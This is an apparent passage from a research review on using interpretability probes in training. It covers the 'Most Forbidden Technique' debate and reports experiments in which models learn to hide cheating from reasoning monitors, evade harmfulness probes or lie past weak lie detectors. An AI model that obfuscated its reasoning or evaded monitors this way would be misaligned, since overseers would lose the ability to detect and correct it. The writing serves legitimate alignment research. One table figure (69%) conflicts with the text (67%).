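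*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, used probes to encourage a model to correct or withdraw false claims, whereas the experiments so far used them to discourage something. One probe finds factual claims in the answers of Gemma-3-12B, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Two more probes then score the withdrawals and corrections, using representations from a frozen copy of the original model.

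The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of this came from using the probes while the model was answering. The trained model alone made 10% fewer false claims, which is the fairest measure of the reward's effect. Placing corrections in the text contributed another 35 percentage points, because the model then made fewer false claims in the rest of its answer, and repairing the flagged claims contributed the remaining 13. The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce false claims simply by making fewer claims.

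Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to pick the best. The choices were about equally successful with representations from the original model and from the trained one. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and they say that more training might change the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers, so any consistent mistakes it made would affect both the probes and their evaluation.

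### From unwanted concepts to required states

Hints, concept labels and interchange training require a network to represent something, whereas most of the experiments above penalise a concept. With a penalised concept, the likely mistake is that a probe misses it while the network still uses it; with a required state, a probe may detect it even though the network doesn't use it. In ORION's paper-folding network, for example, deleting the directions from which a probe could read the state did not reduce accuracy.

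Representations trained with hint or concept losses also need separate tests, because these losses normally send gradients through the readout and so adapt the representation to it. The distinction between expression and reliance also applies, since it closely matches the distinction between encoding information and using it.

If a new probe can read harmfulness after training, a monitor can still be built on it, regardless of how the model uses that information. Refitting a probe is less useful for checking whether a network follows a sorting algorithm, because the network may sort without using the algorithm state that the probe reads.

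It is also unclear how often a required state would move or turn nonlinear. The background moved because using it still helped the network predict the labels. Training creates no pressure to move a required state that helps with the task, but hints can conflict with an easier way to get the answer, as they seemed to in the insertion-sort network that sorted its list too early. None of the experiments with rewards or reliance penalties trained a network on an algorithm's intermediate states, so they don't show whether a reward would preserve such states better than a loss.

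Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise golf balls by the tee when there is one and by the ball otherwise, using penalties that applied only to the relevant images. This two-branch rule is the closest they come to a written procedure. In images with a tee, covering the tee lowered the classifier's score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. In images without a tee, the classifier behaved like one trained to rely on the ball. The underlying image model was frozen, so the training could not change its representations.

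## Whether model internals should be used in training

Whether monitors still work after training on a probe depends on how the training is done. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether developers should train on hidden representations at all. The dispute is mostly about unwanted behaviour in large language models, such as deception. But the arguments also apply to a network trained to represent the states of an algorithm, because in both cases a measurement of the network's internals becomes a training target.

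### The most forbidden technique

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the main objection its name when he called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). He argues that developers may train on a model's output, but never on their analysis of how the model produced it. They need that analysis to detect misbehaviour, and if they train on it, the model learns to hide its reasoning.

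Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had likewise argued in 2022 that penalising whatever a detector flags as a bad thought partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. For example, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating on coding tasks, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, prompted Mowshowitz's post.

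### Saving the test for the end

A more specific version of the objection is that developers should keep interpretability as a held-out test of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it really does what people intend. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) gives a numerical example. Suppose 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

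If developers add the test to the loss, the model will pass, but MacDermott expects the chance that it is aligned to stay at about 10%. If they run the test only after training and discard every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of every 100 will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developers would need between five and six complete training runs to get a model that passes.

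*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after passing = (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass) × odds before the test

Training on the test pushes the first factor towards 1, but it may also raise the second. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better than MacDermott's 50% even if the test had become useless, and they would need only one run. MacDermott's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that training on the test leaves that share at 10%. This assumption is hard to check because nobody can directly measure how many models are aligned.

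### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended work on the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that all training pushes a model towards some stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on hidden representations. Some goals may also be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than because it knows someone is watching.

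Nanda doesn't know whether leading developers should use such methods, and expects the risk to vary a great deal from method to method. A penalty has to be very robust if the model can do well at its task only by defeating it. If there is another good way to do the task, the penalty only has to be harder to evade than the alternative is to learn.

Nanda worries more about probes that developers retrain during training than about frozen ones, because repeated retraining may produce a model that no probe can read. Experiments so far have had mixed results. New linear probes still worked in language models after regular probe updates, but not in a very small network after frequent ones.

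The purpose of the training matters too. Nanda expects that training a model to write tidier code would do little damage to a lie detector, whereas penalising reward hacking might damage it. It is also unclear whether interpretability works as a test at all, and in February 2026 Nanda knew of no lie detector worth trusting.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reproduces a comment in which Bronson Schoen replied that the essential point is to have a held-out detector. Developers who train on outputs can still look for problems in the written reasoning, and then in the hidden representations. If they train on the hidden representations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to hide it there. Nanda answered that a model's internals allow many checks. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are models trained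 to answer questions about another model's hidden representations. This answers Schoen only if at least one of those checks still works after the training.

### Keeping rewards away from beliefs

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about straightforward training of language models, but he defends using model internals in training for a different design, based on the human brain. People are distressed when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular beliefs, which makes it a kind of interpretability system connected to a reward.

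In his account, the beliefs survive this because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes how good or bad a thought seems, but it can't directly rewrite the beliefs that triggered that thought, so there is no direct training pressure to hide them. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way.

On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction about a system that already has two ways to deceive, only one of which a probe detects. If the system happens to try the undetected one, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. The separation stops rewards from directly creating an undetectable plan, but not from selecting one that already exists. Byrnes thinks the design is worth studying and accepts that it might not work.

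In March 2026, the pseudonymous writer williawa argued in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* that training on outputs can't distinguish a well-meaning model from a scheming one that produces the same outputs. Williawa therefore expects future methods to train on what happens inside the model.

However, williawa accepts that simply adding a probe's score to the loss will fail. Reward hacking probably depends on many parts of the model, but the probe measures only one direction. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can lower the score fastest by rotating the representation slightly away from that direction without changing the behaviour.

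Using the score as a reward should work better, because the reward only makes some of the model's existing behaviours more common. If an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 attempts as cheating, very few of the other 16 will be cheats it missed, so training mostly reinforces honest attempts.

This argument is more convincing for early training than for later training. If the missed cheats get more reward than honest attempts, training reinforces them more strongly and their share can grow, which is the problem Byrnes describes in the correction. Williawa also concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligent model deliberately trying to defeat the probe.

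In a comment, williawa ranks the options from worst to best: gradients through the probe, the probe's score as a reward, a reward computed on a frozen copy of the model, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires. The harmfulness experiments support ranking the first option below the second, since gradients through the probe did most of the damage to the original monitor.

### Goodfire's aims and its answer to critics

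Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by the company's chief scientist Tom McGrath, proposes to control what a model learns from each training example. If an example solves a maths problem in pirate slang, ordinary training teaches the model both the maths and the slang. Goodfire wants to split the weight update into parts that people can understand, then keep the maths and drop the slang.

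Deleting the slang's direction from each update doesn't work, because the model learns the slang another way. McGrath's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the procedure that calculates the updates). In practice, this means changing what the model is trained to do instead of blocking one way of learning to do it.

McGrath accepts that naive training against a probe spoils the probe, but argues that better designs can avoid this. He cites Prasad and colleagues' work on false claims, in which the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the model and still worked on the trained model.

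McGrath suggests preserving a held-out test by using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, but a final test happens once, so it can use slow, compute-intensive methods such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model. McGrath acknowledges that the proposal needs extensive testing and that the tools may all fail together if they share an assumption about how networks represent information.

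A critic in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) objects that choosing among the parts of an update is safe only if people can interpret every part correctly. Otherwise, the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. The frozen-copy result doesn't answer this objection, because that experiment used a reward and did not split up the updates.

### How independent the monitors are

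Using some tools for training and others for testing works only if the two sets don't fail in the same way. New probes often worked where Fel and colleagues' original probes had failed, but developers can't fit a new probe to a kind of deception they haven't discovered, because they have no labelled examples of it.

A test can also stop working even if nobody trains on it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of the evidence by a researcher at the organisation Aether, describes an experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained models on programming tasks in which the models could cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code. General deception probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 before training and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards. This drop occurred even when the probes weren't used in training. A new probe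 fitted to this kind of cheating still detected it perfectly.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports a similar effect for written reasoning. Training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe too, even if the monitor used in training sees only the outputs. So a test can become less informative even when it is left out of the loss, and developers have to check that it still detects known cases after training.

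### Whether honest solutions are easy to find

Nanda's and williawa's arguments both assume the model can find a good alternative to the behaviour the probe penalises. The Aether review uses this condition to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe didn't detect. No honest answer could earn a high reward, and the models learned to evade some probes. Prasad and colleagues' model had the easier option of stating what it knew and admitting ignorance otherwise.

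Training against a detector also works better when the detector catches more lies. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises experiments by the research organisation FAR on training models against lie detectors. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, the models lied less than 25% of the time.

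These results are good evidence that training on internals doesn't always teach evasion. They don't show what happens on tasks where honest work is much harder than cheating, which is where a developer would most want the penalty to work.

### From research to leading laboratories

People who agree on all this can still disagree about whether the research is wise. Nanda expects little immediate harm because leading laboratories would have to modify complicated training systems. A commenter replied that the change would take a few days at most. According to another comment, laboratories have long used reward models, which are much like probes on a model's final layer. Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be only "fairly annoying" to set up. Technical difficulty therefore seems to offer little protection against this simplest version.

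Schoen expects laboratories to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide misbehaviour, and calls this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test techniques for this effect, but the tests help only if laboratories wait for the results.

In a discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform*, McGrath wrote that he would endorse using such techniques to train the most advanced models only after someone had found a strong way to separate training from testing. He thinks leading laboratories would make poor customers, since there are few of them and they could build the technology themselves. But he did not promise to refuse their business, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or a method that met his conditions. Critics found it hard to see how else a company valued at $1.25 billion would make money.

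Laboratories can accidentally train against a check that they meant to keep out of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers in January 2026 to prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice". But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that technical errors exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal, and that one error went unnoticed for a long time.

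### When the target is a state the designer wants

The held-out argument also applies to hint and concept losses, which reward a network when a reader can decode a specified state from its hidden representations. The state will be decodable in almost every network trained this way, whether or not the network uses it to compute the answer. Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence about the computation, even though no deception is involved.

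For example, a network might track the contents of three boxes. The designer adds a readout that outputs the contents after every move, and uses the readout's errors as an auxiliary loss. The designer keeps two other checks out of training.

One is an interchange intervention. In the earlier box example, the boxes start with a key, a coin and a ring, and the moves swap boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, which leaves the coin in box 3. After the first move, the designer replaces the part of the hidden representation that the readout uses with its value from another problem, in which the boxes hold the ring, the key and the coin. If the network uses those contents to work out its answer, it should now answer that box 3 holds the ring. If it doesn't use them, it will still answer the coin.

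The other check uses sequences much longer than those in training. Suppose that 20 of every 100 trained networks really use the contents they display, and the checks have the following invented pass rates.

| Check | Role | Pass rate, networks that use the contents | Pass rate, other networks | Share of remaining networks that use the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | Training | 100% | 100% | 20% |
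| Swaps | Testing | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Longer sequences | Testing | 90% | 30% | 87% |

The readout leaves the share at 20%, the swaps raise it to 67%, and the test on longer sequences raises it to 87%. The last figure assumes that the two tests fail independently. If every network that wrongly passed the swaps also handled longer sequences, the second test would add nothing and the share would stay at 67%.

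Training on the readout could still be worthwhile if it led more networks to use the displayed contents. This is most likely when the design gives the network no other way to compute the answer, as in the parity networks whose attention layers Shaw and colleagues compiled in advance.

If a network fails the swaps, the designer could add them to the loss, which is called interchange intervention training. This might produce a better network, but those swaps would no longer be an independent test. New swaps would have to involve combinations that training had not covered, since one of Geiger and colleagues' digit networks passed almost every swap on its training data but failed most of them on the test data. Repeatedly adjusting the design to improve a test score can also make the test less independent, though more slowly than training on it. The designer should therefore test on the longer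 sequences only after the design is final.
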